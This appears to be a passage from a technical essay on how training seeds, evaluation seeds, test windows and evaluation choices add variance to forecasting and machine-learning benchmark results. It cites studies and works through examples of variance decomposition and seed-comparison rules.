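The method also assumes that the test period behaves roughly the same way throughout. On a synthetic electricity dataset, Hopformer's error was 0.204 lower than that of a network called TimeMixer, with a 95% interval from 0.156 to 0.253. The gap was 0.360 in the first half of the test year and 0.049 in the second, both outside the interval. The interval may be a fair estimate of the average gap over that year, but it would be a poor forecast of the gap in the next six months. Comparing the halves is easy, and for a segment as short as ETTh1's it may be more informative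 than the interval.

*Hopformer* reports two standard deviations for each model, which many papers merge into one. For the deviation across origins, it averages each origin's error over the seeds and takes the standard deviation of those averages. For the deviation across seeds, it averages each seed's error over the origins and does the same. The figures below are for MASE, the mean absolute error divided by the average error of a simple rule that repeats the value from one day or one week earlier.

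| Model and dataset | Deviation across origins | Deviation across seeds | What the seed changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopformer, electricity prices | 0.411 | 0.001 | model retrained |
| TFT, electricity prices | 0.541 | 0.055 | model retrained |
| MOIRAI, electricity prices | 0.452 | 0.001 | sampling of forecasts only |
| Chronos-2, electricity prices | 0.351 | n/a | nothing |
| Hopformer, synthetic sales | 0.033 | 0.049 | model retrained |

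The deviation across origins shows how much harder some days are to forecast than others. It is not a standard error. Dividing 0.411 by √366 gives 0.021, which would be the standard error only if the 366 days were independent. Neither column can replace the other, because Hopformer's error varies about 400 times more between days than between seeds on electricity prices, but more between seeds on the synthetic sales data.

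Hopformer and MOIRAI have the same seed deviation, 0.001, for different reasons. The team retrained Hopformer for each seed. MOIRAI is a pretrained model whose weights stayed fixed, and its seeds controlled only the random sampling of forecasts. For Chronos-2, the team reports "n/a" instead of the misleading zeros that Abraha and Lucet reported.

### Resampling old draws and making new ones

A researcher with 10,000 scored windows can estimate Monte Carlo error by bootstrapping the results or by rerunning the test with a new evaluation seed. Windmann and colleagues do both and distinguish between them. Their bootstrap resamples the existing windows with their faults already applied, so its intervals describe variation within that set. A new evaluation seed draws new windows and new faults.

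For a plain average over many random draws, bootstrapping the sample and rerunning the model with new evaluation seeds should give nearly the same standard error, and the bootstrap takes less compute because the model doesn't have to run again. The results differ when rare draws strongly affect the average. Suppose one fault in 10,000 gives a forecast error of 200 (an invented figure). Such faults add 200 / 10,000 = 0.02 to the true average error. A sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and then no bootstrap of that sample will contain one either, so the measured error will be too low and the interval too narrow. Several new evaluation seeds would probably reveal the problem.

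The methods also give different results when a benchmark scores every window exactly once. Rerunning the clean test then produces the same score, but a bootstrap over the windows still gives an interval because it treats them as a random sample from a larger collection. This interval is meant to estimate test-period error, and when windows overlap it is far too narrow unless the researcher resamples blocks of consecutive windows.

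### Forecasters that sample their own forecasts

Some forecasters add their own randomness during the test. *C2FAR* (Bergsma, Zeyl and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that predicts a probability distribution for the next value, draws a value from it, feeds that value back in as input and repeats until the end of the horizon. Each complete path is a rollout. The system generates 500 rollouts for each forecast and uses their median as the point forecast.

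They tested the stability of this step and of tuning separately. Repeating the evaluation six times with different seeds made a negligible difference to the error on all four datasets. To examine tuning, they replaced each selected model with the second-best one on the validation data, and the results were less stable. The versions with more hyperparameters lost more accuracy, and one of them became clearly worse at forecasting electricity use. They did not retrain any model with the same hyperparameters and a new shuffle of the data, so the six repeats show only that 500 rollouts are enough for a stable error estimate.

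The number of rollouts also affects the average score, which more test windows cannot correct. Suppose a model's predicted distribution is right and has variance v. Its exact mean then has an expected squared error of v. The average of M sampled paths misses the exact mean by a random amount with variance v/M, so the expected squared error becomes

v × (1 + 1/M)

With 25 samples the error is 4% too high, and with 500 it is 0.2% too high. Testing on a million windows would measure the extra 4% precisely but would not remove it. Bergsma and colleagues used 25 rollouts to compare candidates on validation data, where speed mattered, and 500 for the final test. They used 5,000 to estimate how often the true value falls inside a 99% interval, because extreme outcomes are rare in a small sample. A benchmark that compares sampled forecasts with those of a deterministic model should therefore report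 the number of samples along with the number of windows.

### Changing the rule is not redrawing the sample

Evaluators choose the number of rollouts, the metric, the horizon and the way of combining errors, among other settings. A new metric changes the quantity being estimated, while a new seed gives another estimate of the same quantity. People sometimes include changes in both settings and seeds under "evaluation noise" because either can reorder a leaderboard.

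*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) measures how far such choices can move a ranking. It compares 24 forecasting methods and a simple reference on monthly sales for 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace where companies hire technicians. Many of the methods refit at every forecast date, so they are not frozen, but the distinction between a rule and a draw still applies. The marketplace's own method takes the value from the same month a year earlier and adjusts it for recent growth. It ranked 2nd of 19 at forecasting total sales and 23rd of 25 at forecasting individual customers. When both comparisons used the same 19 methods and the same forecast dates, it ranked 2nd for total sales and 17th for individual customers.

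They then resampled the customers 2,000 times and ranked the methods again each time. The marketplace's method came 23rd in 1,992 of the resamples and never moved by more than one place. The customer-level ranking is very stable when the sample changes, but it still supports the opposite choice of method from the ranking on total sales. The two rankings disagree because the ups and downs of individual customers largely cancel in the total, which leaves a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, and the median customer by 32%.

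Rankings also depend on the metric. Islam and Mohammed ranked methods separately by the quality of their point forecasts and their prediction intervals. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.39, and the best method for point forecasts came eleventh for intervals. Two methods, including the decision-tree program LightGBM, had a lower average scaled error than the marketplace's method but were significantly worse on absolute errors pooled across all forecasts.

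The amount of pooled data also affects significance tests. In the Diebold–Mariano test on 126 pooled errors for total sales, no method was significantly better than the marketplace's own, but 19 were in the test on 66,068 pooled errors for individual customers. Customers share the same months, so their errors are not independent. Islam and Mohammed therefore repeated the customer test on 25 monthly averages, and all 19 differences remained significant, though dependence could change the conclusion where the margins are smaller.

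In the sensor-fault benchmark, Chronos-2's results varied with the channels scored, although its weights were unchanged. When Windmann and colleagues scored forecasts of all seven ETTh1 channels, a stuck sensor hurt Chronos-2 most, raising its error by 45%. When they scored only oil temperature, the worst fault was attenuation (shrinking of the recorded values), which raised the error by 69%. More evaluation seeds would make each figure more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

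Averaging over seeds makes sense because seeds are interchangeable. There is no similar reason to average a method's rank on total sales with its rank on individual customers, because a company needs one forecast or the other. An evaluator should report the two ranks separately and say which decision each serves.

Repeating a test with new draws also won't expose a mistake in the scoring rule. Islam and Mohammed first found that the marketplace's automatic system for choosing a method for each customer was much worse than always using the simple baseline, with a very large test statistic. But they had divided the system's errors by a smaller number than they used for the individual methods, which inflated its error score by a constant factor. After they corrected this, the system closed 55% of the gap between the baseline and the best choice in hindsight.

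## What varies when a model is trained again

A new training seed can change a model's score even if the test stays the same. Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each random choice in training contributes to that change, and how much averaging over retrained models improves a comparison's reliability.

### Changing one random choice at a time

They used five tasks. One network sorted small photographs into ten classes, and another labelled each pixel of a photograph by the object it belonged to. BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted whether one piece of text implied another. A network with a single hidden layer predicted how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune system molecule.

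For each task, they fixed the hyperparameters at reasonable values and gave every random choice its own seed. They then changed one seed 200 times while holding the others constant. To measure the effect of the hyperparameter search, they held the training seeds fixed and ran 20 independent searches with each of three search methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search.

| What changed | Repeats | Variance of the test score |
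|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | 200 | largest |
| Initial weights | 200 | generally less than half that of the data |
| Order of training examples | 200 | about the same as initial weights |
| Hyperparameter search | 20 per search method | on average, about the same as initial weights |

A source with half the variance of another has 71% of its standard deviation. If new data typically shifts accuracy by one point, new initial weights might therefore shift it by up to 0.7 of a point. The variances don't add up to the total because the sources are not independent. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that the total variation on their tasks was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record score to the next.

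The figures for the two BERT tasks leave out part of the training variance, because every run started from the same downloaded BERT and the seed set only the initial weights of the small classifier on top. Sellam and colleagues repeated the pretraining, which this experiment held fixed.

### What the "data" figure measures

The largest component of the variance includes more than evaluation noise. Bouthillier and colleagues tested each retrained model on the examples left out of its training sample, so the training and test examples changed together in every repeat. The resulting variance combines the effect of learning from different examples with the effect of being tested on different ones.

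Their own check suggests that the test examples matter more. If a classifier is wrong with probability τ on each of n independent test examples, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

√(τ × (1 − τ) / n)

With an error rate of 10%, the binomial standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 test images and 1.9 points for 250 test examples. On the three classification tasks, this formula came close to the variation observed when the data were redrawn, even though it assumes a fixed error rate and so ignores any change in the model.

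The ranking of the sources therefore depends on the size of the test set, and the finding that initial weights matter less than data applies to benchmarks with test sets of this size. Four times as many test examples would halve the standard deviation in the formula. The variation from initial weights would shrink only to the extent that it reflects luck on particular test examples rather than real differences between the trained models.

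A forecaster trained on ETTh1 can't go through the same experiment, because the dataset holds only one history and one test period.

### Why a hundred runs can be worth two

Researchers commonly allow for training variance by searching for hyperparameters once, training the winning configuration with k different seeds, and averaging the k scores. If the runs were independent, the average would have variance V / k, where V is the variance of a single run. But all k runs share the hyperparameters from one search. If the search settled on poor values, every run suffers from them, and the average does too. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of such an average as

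V / k + ((k − 1) / k) × ρ × V

Here ρ is the average correlation between the runs. A positive ρ means that if a researcher repeated the whole experiment with a new search, the k scores would tend to rise or fall together. As k grows, the first term approaches zero, but the second approaches ρ × V.

With invented values of V = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is 0.60 for five runs and 0.46 for 100 runs. It would be 0.45 for five independent runs, so in this example 100 correlated runs give a slightly less precise average than five independent ones.

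The thorough alternative is to run a new search for every one of the k runs. In their experiments, 100 runs done this way took 1,070 hours of computing, while one search followed by 100 runs took 21. They then looked for ways to make the cheap version more reliable, and compared three:

| What changed between the 100 runs | Number of fully independent runs that would be as precise |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | at most 2 |
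| Data only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the hyperparameter search | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

Changing every source of randomness between runs takes no more computing than changing only the initial weights. Individual scores vary more, but they are less correlated, so their average is a better estimate of expected performance.

The first row makes the common practice of reporting several initialisation seeds look very poor, but only for a particular goal. Bouthillier and colleagues wanted to estimate the expected score of a procedure over new datasets as well as new seeds. Someone who asks only how a published recipe performs on ETTh1, with the published hyperparameters, wants the data and hyperparameters to stay fixed. For that question, runs that share them are not misleading, and their average becomes more precise as seeds are added. Testing whether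 an architecture is better once each user has tuned it requires repeating the hyperparameter search.

### A rule for deciding which procedure is better

Their decision rule uses Reimers and Gurevych's second definition, the probability that a run of procedure A beats a run of procedure B. The researcher trains both procedures k times, pairs the runs (ideally with the same data split and seeds in each pair), and calculates the share of pairs that A wins. A bootstrap over the pairs gives an interval for that share. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

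If A wins 23 of 29 pairs, its share is 0.79 and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.93, so A passes. If it wins only 18, the interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.79. That includes 0.5, so the researcher should draw no conclusion.

The first condition rules out differences that chance could explain, and the second rules out those too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues chose 0.75 as a convention because it separated noise from published improvements on their five tasks. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both procedures, a share of 0.75 means that A's average is better by about one standard deviation of single-run scores.

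The number of pairs depends on the threshold γ:

N ≥ ((z₁ + z₂) / (√6 × (γ − 0.5)))²

With false positive and false negative rates both limited to 5%, z₁ and z₂ are each 1.645. For γ = 0.75 the formula gives 29 pairs. For γ = 0.6 it gives 181, and for γ = 0.55 more than 700, so small advantages take many pairs to establish.

They tested the rule against two common practices on simulated scores, using the variances they had measured and 50 runs per procedure.

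| Method | Declares a winner when there is no difference | Misses a meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages, and require a gap typical of published improvements | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

Comparing averages did badly because its threshold was fixed at the typical published gap, about two standard deviations of a single run. The method therefore missed real advantages of between one and two standard deviations, however many runs supported them. An ordinary t-test on the averages would avoid this, because its threshold falls as runs are added. The table therefore shows an advantage over a fixed threshold, and is little evidence against comparing averages in general. The rule also worked when the simulated runs shared one hyperparameter search, though the error rates were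 somewhat worse. It doesn't apply to purchased or downloaded models, because nobody can rerun their training.

### Forecasters trained with new seeds

Few forecasting studies use close to 29 runs, and three seeds are common. *On Reporting Robust and Trustworthy Conclusions from Model Comparison Studies* (2023) describes many repeated runs of time-series and image models, and warns that neural network experiments can easily lead to wrong conclusions when only the seed differs.

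In *Position*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) compared five well-known forecasters on 14 datasets. They ran one search of 40 trials to choose hyperparameters, then trained the chosen configuration with three seeds. This is the low-compute design described above, so the spread across seeds leaves out variation from the search. They report the mean and the best of the three runs, each averaged over four forecast horizons. Some of their mean squared errors are below.

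| Dataset | Model | Mean of three runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | iTransformer | 0.4244 | 0.4217 |
| ETTh1 | TimeXer | 0.4252 | 0.4204 |
| Pedestrian counts | PatchTST | 0.2915 | 0.2885 |
| Pedestrian counts | TimeMixer | 0.2923 | 0.2859 |
| Exchange rates | TimeXer | 0.6973 | 0.6667 |
| Exchange rates | iTransformer | 0.6995 | 0.6621 |
| Beijing air quality | iTransformer | 0.5801 | 0.5719 |
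| Beijing air quality | PatchTST | 0.8643 | 0.5758 |

In the first three pairs, the model with the better mean has a worse best run than the other model. On pedestrian counts and exchange rates, these are also the top two models, so which one ranks first depends on whether the ranking uses the mean or the best run. The best run can't be identified without the test data, but the reversals show that the gaps between these models are smaller than the differences between runs of the same model.

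In the Beijing figures, PatchTST's best run is close to iTransformer's, but its mean error is far higher, so at least one of its runs must have gone badly wrong. PatchTST ranks second of the five by its best run and last by its mean. TimeMixer failed even more badly on exchange rates, where its best error was 1.40 and its mean was 33,705. Because of that one dataset, TimeMixer's average error over all 14 datasets is 2,408 when calculated from the means, compared with 0.76 from the best runs.

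Average ranks limit the effect of one failed run. By mean absolute error, iTransformer has the best average rank when Brigato and colleagues use the mean of three runs, but TimeMixer does when they use the best run. However, their table gives TimeMixer identical results on two unrelated datasets, Electricity and ETTm2, which looks like a copying mistake. The Electricity entries put TimeMixer last on absolute error, and correcting them might put it first in both rankings. This possible mistake does not affect the reversals within single datasets.

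Retraining had almost no effect on DLinear, the simplest of the five, whose forecast is essentially a weighted sum of past readings. On the Weather dataset, its mean error was 0.2442 and its best was 0.2441. With a squared-error loss, such a model has one lowest training error, and training gets close to it from almost any starting point. Tuning made a much larger difference. At the 96-step horizon on the same dataset, a hyperparameter search cut DLinear's error by 15%, from 0.198 with standard settings to 0.168. Running an untuned baseline with three seeds would therefore give a precise estimate of an error about 18% higher than the tuned model's.

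In a larger journal version of the study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) evaluated eight models on the same number of datasets and again found that slight changes in set-up could overturn claims of progress. They trained about 5,000 networks for the hyperparameter searches, but most of those networks differ in their settings, so they give little evidence of how much one fixed recipe varies from seed to seed.

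Published gains are often about as large as these differences. In *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2025) compared a new forecaster, EntroPE, with 13 others on eight datasets, averaging over three seeds. EntroPE's average squared error was about 3.2% below PatchTST's, which puts it near 0.330, while its closest rival, CALF, scored 0.333. In the experiments of Brigato and colleagues, the error of PatchTST's best run on ETTh1 was 1.6% below its three-run mean. Averaging over eight datasets cancels much of this noise, so the gain over PatchTST may well be real. The 1% lead over CALF is harder to trust without knowing how much each model varies between seeds.

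### The same accuracy with different forecasts

Retrained models can have the same average error but make their errors on different days. Klee and Xia (2025), in *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning*, measured how much the forecasts change. They trained each model ten times, changing only the seed, on daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products (the M5 dataset) and 4,036 products from the Ecuadorian grocer Favorita.

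They set negative forecasts to zero and rounded the rest to whole units, which removes small differences for products that rarely sell. For each product and day, they then divided the standard deviation of the ten forecasts by the mean. A value of 10% means that retraining the model typically changes a forecast of about 100 units by 10 units.

| Model | M5, median | M5, exceeded by one forecast in ten | Favorita, median | Favorita, exceeded by one forecast in ten |
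|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 6.1% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 4.1% | 15.2% | 5.0% | 14.1% |
| PatchTST | 3.3% | 11.1% | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| TiDE | 3.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| AutoGluon ensemble | 0.0% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 4.3% |

For the median forecast, PatchTST was the steadiest of the four single networks on M5 and the least steady on Favorita, so an architecture's stability can depend on the dataset. The ensemble combines 12 models, some of which give the same forecast whatever the seed, and averaging cancels part of the variation in the others. It was also the most accurate method on M5. On Favorita, the single networks and the pretrained Chronos models were more accurate, so a planner there would have to choose between the ensemble's steadier forecasts and more accurate ones.

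These figures describe individual forecasts and don't show whether a new seed changes how the models rank by accuracy. They matter to a company that retrains regularly, because its orders for some products would change by a fifth even though sales had not changed.

### When one run is a poor guide

Training variance can also depend sharply on the amount of training data. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, studied Bayesian deep learning methods, in which a network predicts a probability distribution instead of a single number. They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower when the predicted distribution is concentrated near the recorded value. For each of six regression datasets, they fixed a test set and trained every method 50 times at each of nine training sizes, from 10 to 2,000 examples. Every run drew new training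 examples and new initial weights, so the spread in scores reflects both.

More data usually made the runs agree more closely. But for two methods, the spread on several real datasets shrank at first and then rose to a peak at an intermediate size. On a dataset of robot arm movement, a single network called MAP was least reliable with 500 training examples. One run's score typically differed from the 50-run average by 40.4% of that average, and only 14.0% of single runs came within 10% of it. On a dataset of bicycle hire in Seoul, the typical difference was 93.6%, and the chance of coming within 10% was 5.9%. A paper that reported one run at that size would almost certainly misstate the method's average score.

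The peak in the robot-arm data stayed at 500 examples when Zhan and colleagues used 20, 30 or 50 runs, so the number of runs does not explain it. They also report that the variance across runs predicts the error of a single run, with rank correlations above 0.96 on the real datasets. This is nearly true by definition, because both measure how far the same runs scatter around their average. Even so, a pilot of about 20 runs at each training size would show where more runs are needed.

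The two unstable methods both train a network to predict its own uncertainty. For a prediction with mean μ and variance σ², the standard loss on a recorded value y is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The loss pulls μ towards the recorded value y in proportion to (y − μ) / σ². A network that fits some examples badly can reduce its loss by predicting a large σ² for them, which weakens the pull and slows further learning on those examples. Whether this happens in a given run can depend on its initial weights and training examples. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the loss with β-NLL, a version that restores some of the pull on badly fitted examples, the irregular peaks became much smaller. They treat this as evidence that the loss contributes to the instability, but don't claim it is the whole cause.

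Deep Ensembles, one of the two unstable methods, averages five networks. Averaging did not remove the peaks here, although the ensemble that Klee and Xia tested was much steadier than single networks. The peaks probably remained because all five networks shared the same architecture and loss, so the same weakness could affect several of them at once. The AutoGluon ensemble, by contrast, mixes different kinds of model.

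### Why retrained models can differ more under faults

The test data discussed so far resemble the training data. A sensor-fault benchmark tests models on inputs unlike any they were trained on, and the scores of retrained models can vary much more on these inputs than on clean data.

Suppose two sensors, A and B, always give the same reading x while they work, and the value to be forecast is x plus unpredictable noise with variance 0.40. The model forecasts a × A + b × B. On clean data the forecast equals (a + b) × x, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has the lowest possible error, 0.40.

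The two inputs are identical, so training shifts both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference a − b keeps its initial random value. Weights that start at 0.4 and −0.2 end at 0.8 and 0.2, and swapping the starting values swaps the final ones.

Now let a fault add noise with variance 0.25 to sensor A. The model's error rises by a² × 0.25.

| Trained weights (a, b) | Clean error | Error with fault on A | Error with fault on B | Average of the two faults |
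|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.410 | 0.485 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.410 | 0.560 | 0.485 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 0.463 | 0.463 |

The three models are indistinguishable on clean data, so validating on it gives no reason to prefer any of them. If a benchmark picks the faulty sensor at random, the first two models tie, but the third is still better.

Real networks have far more weights and real sensors are never identical, so validation data usually favour some weights slightly over others. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would also push this model towards equal weights. But similar choices arise wherever inputs carry overlapping information. PatchTST forecasts each channel from its own history, so it can't favour one sensor over another, but neighbouring hours of one sensor are often nearly equal, and a model that relies heavily on one hour will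 make larger errors when a spike hits that hour.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a training procedure as underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The paper shows that such models can behave differently once deployed, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics.

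In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that swap subject and object, where "the nurse thanked the driver" does not imply "the driver thanked the nurse", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so ordinary test accuracy was almost no help in identifying which copies had learned to use word order.

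Retraining a model can give different results even with the same seed. Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026), in *The Unreliable Narrator*, studied LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, under different software environments. Ordinary predictions were robust, but the networks' internal states changed, as did their outputs when extrapolating. With the same environment, seed and data, the results were identical.

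When several candidates are nearly tied on clean validation error, the selection rule that Windmann and colleagues use may pick a robust or a fragile model largely by chance, and a new training seed can change the choice. Clean scores that vary little across seeds are therefore no evidence that scores under faults also vary little. Measuring the variation under faults requires testing the retrained models on faulty inputs.

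Adding simulated faults to the validation data would help the search select the robust candidates. It would also change the training procedure, because the choice of faults would help determine the model. The selection would help only with faults that resemble the simulated ones. In the example with two sensors, validation with faults on sensor A alone would select the model with weights 0.2 and 0.8, which does worst when sensor B fails.

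## How the two sources combine

A retrained model's score contains randomness from both training and testing. To measure each source and find out whether more seeds or more windows would remove it, a researcher can write every error as a sum of effects and work out how averaging changes each one.

### One error as a sum of effects

Take one retrained model, tested on one window under one simulated fault. Its error is

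error = μ + T + W + P + I + D

The table gives invented values for a forecast made during a cold spell.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μ, procedure mean | average error of the procedure over all seeds, windows and faults | 0.450 |
| T, training-seed effect | how much worse this model is overall than the procedure's average | +0.008 |
| W, window effect | how much harder this window is than average for every procedure | +0.200 |
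| P, procedure-by-window effect | how much worse this procedure does on this window than W would suggest | −0.030 |
| I, seed-by-window interaction | how much worse this model does on this window than its sister models, after allowing for T | +0.050 |
| D, residual draw noise | effect of the particular fault drawn | −0.040 |

The values add up to an error of 0.638. Every term after μ averages to zero, and V(T), V(W) and so on are the variances of these terms. The split holds even if the effects are not simple, because I and D include whatever the other terms miss, but the formulas below assume that seeds and windows are drawn independently.

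Suppose a researcher trains S models with one procedure and tests all of them on the same K windows, with a fresh fault for every model and window. The average of all S × K errors then contains S different values of T, so T contributes V(T)/S to its variance. W and P take only K different values, however many models there are, and contribute V(W)/K and V(P)/K. I and D take a new value for every pairing of model and window. Adding the pieces gives

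variance of the mean = V(T)/S + (V(W) + V(P))/K + (V(I) + V(D))/(S × K)

With one seed and a million windows, nearly all the remaining variance is V(T), which more testing can't reduce. With a hundred seeds and a few windows, most of what remains is usually V(W) + V(P), and more training can't reduce that.

Comparing two procedures on the same windows removes W, because a hard window raises both averages by the same amount. If the procedures have equal and independent components, then

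variance of the difference = 2 × [V(T)/S + V(P)/K + (V(I) + V(D))/(S × K)]

P does not cancel. If one architecture performs well in cold spells and the other on hot afternoons, a sample with many cold spells favours the first, and retraining both a hundred times will not correct this. When both procedures face the same fault on each window, the part of D that affects them equally does cancel.

HumanEval, a language-model benchmark of 164 programming problems, shows how much the cancellation can help. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Pairing the answers by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

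For a claim about one frozen model, T is part of the quantity being measured, and I adds to the differences between windows.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains one procedure with three seeds and scores each model under the same four evaluation seeds (invented errors).

| | Evaluation seed 1 | Evaluation seed 2 | Evaluation seed 3 | Evaluation seed 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
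| Training seed 1 | 0.440 | 0.441 | 0.447 | 0.440 | 0.442 |
| Training seed 2 | 0.445 | 0.451 | 0.454 | 0.446 | 0.449 |
| Training seed 3 | 0.456 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.458 | 0.459 |
| Mean | 0.447 | 0.451 | 0.454 | 0.448 | 0.450 |

Scores here are in thousandths, so 0.450 becomes 450. Each score's remainder is what is left after removing its row and column effects. For training seed 1 and evaluation seed 2, the remainder is 441 − 442 − 451 + 450 = −2. The squares of the twelve remainders sum to 16, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 gives a remainder variance of 2.7.

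The three row means, 442, 449 and 459, have a variance of 73. Each averages four scores, so the remainder contributes 2.7 / 4 = 0.7 of that variance, and the training-seed component is 72.3. The four column means have a variance of 10. The remainder contributes 2.7 / 3 = 0.9 of that, so the evaluation-seed component is 9.1.

| Component | Variance (thousandths squared) | Standard deviation of a score |
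|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 72.3 | 0.0085 |
| Evaluation seed | 9.1 | 0.0030 |
| Remainder | 2.7 | 0.0016 |

The training-seed component estimates V(T). Each evaluation seed uses a different sample of windows, so the evaluation-seed component contains W and P averaged over that sample, plus any effect of the faults that all three models share. The remainder contains I and the rest of D. Separating W from P would require a second procedure, and separating I from D would require repeated faults on the same window.

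The overall mean is 0.450, and its variance is (72.3/3 + 9.1/4 + 2.7/12) × 10⁻⁶ = 26.6 × 10⁻⁶, which gives a standard error of 0.0052. Using a hundred evaluation seeds instead of four would only lower the standard error to 0.0049. Treating the twelve scores as independent would give 0.0023, less than half the correct figure.

The estimate of V(T) is weak because it rests on three models. If the seed effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between models runs from about 0.004 to 0.054. The crossed layout is still useful, because detecting an interaction between training and evaluation seeds requires scoring retrained models under several evaluation seeds. Windmann and colleagues test their models under five evaluation realisations and examine repeated training and search in a separate check. This design can estimate the size of each source but not their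 interaction.

### Retrained models that fail on different examples

The seed-by-window interaction can be large even when there is no training-seed effect. For example, one model might have errors of 0.3 and 0.5 on two windows, while a retrained copy has errors of 0.5 and 0.3.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models trained from scratch. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The seed determined the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. The researchers also measured agreement between the models' answers using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Between each model and the seed-0 model of the same size, κ peaked near 0.7 early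 in training and fell to about 0.5 by the end, even as accuracy rose.

κ is not a direct measure of V(I), since two models can both be wrong with different answers. But moderate agreement at nearly equal accuracy means that many questions must go one way for one seed and the other way for another.

### A large experiment on lucky seeds

If retrained models fail on different examples, some will do well on a particular test set by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured how much of the spread between seeds comes from this luck. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data).

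At the longest setting, average accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation between runs was 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To test whether such gaps reflected real differences in quality, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000, picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half, and scored them on the other. They beat the average there by only 0.02 points. The best run on the first half did no better than average on the second.

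Jordan then looked at individual images. Among the fully trained networks, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five had a rate of joint success that differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

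Under complete independence, each test image acts like a separate coin with its own chance of error, ε. The variance of the test score between runs would then be

(1 / n²) × Σ ε × (1 − ε)

where n is the number of test images and the sum covers all of them. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost the whole of the observed 0.149. For training that lasted only four passes, the formula predicted 0.22 points and Jordan observed 0.56, so independence failed badly there.

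Jordan's figures for full training also give rough sizes for the components. A random run has a 5.58% chance of misclassifying a random image, so the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.0558 × 0.9442 = 0.053. About 0.021 of that is interaction, in which different runs fail on different images, and 0.032 is difficulty, in which most runs fail on the same images. The seed effect, at about 0.0000001, is negligible for any one image. It matters only because averaging over images shrinks the interaction but not the seed effect. The test set would need about 190,000 images for the two to contribute equally to the spread between runs.

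The split also explains why the usual binomial formula, which uses only the average error rate, gave a variance about 2.5 times too large. The formula treats differences in difficulty between images as noise, even though every run is tested on the same images.

### Correcting the spread between seeds

On a test set with n examples and no random faults, the additive model gives

variance between retrained models on the test set = V(T) + V(I)/n

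Since V(I) can't be negative, the spread on a test set tends to exaggerate the spread in true quality. Jordan proves this as a theorem about expected values, for test examples drawn independently from one source. The average over possible test sets of the variance between runs is at least as large as the variance of the runs' true error rates. The proof expresses the test-set variance as

(1 − 1/n) × true variance + (1/n) × average variance on a single example

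The variance on a single example is V(T) + V(I), and substituting it gives V(T) + V(I)/n again.

Subtracting the interaction gives an unbiased estimate of the true variance:

estimate of V(T) = n/(n − 1) × [variance of the test scores − (1/n²) × Σ vᵢ]

Here vᵢ is the variance, across runs, of the error on example i. For the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, 0.149² − 0.145² is 0.0012, which gives a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.034 points. Jordan reports 0.033 from unrounded figures. The variance in true accuracy is about one-twentieth of the variance in test-set accuracy.

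The estimate equals the average covariance between errors on different examples. When some seeds produce models that are better overall, those models make fewer errors throughout the benchmark, so errors on different examples rise and fall together across seeds, whereas luck on a few examples produces no such link.

Few researchers could repeat this correction for a well-trained network, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers and so needs a very large number of runs. On CIFAR-10, the true variance was about 5% of the observed variance. With ten runs instead of 60,000, the observed variance would typically be off by almost half, an error much larger than the true variance. The correction is more useful where the seed effect is large, as it was after four passes, when the true spread was 0.52 points and the observed spread was 0.56.

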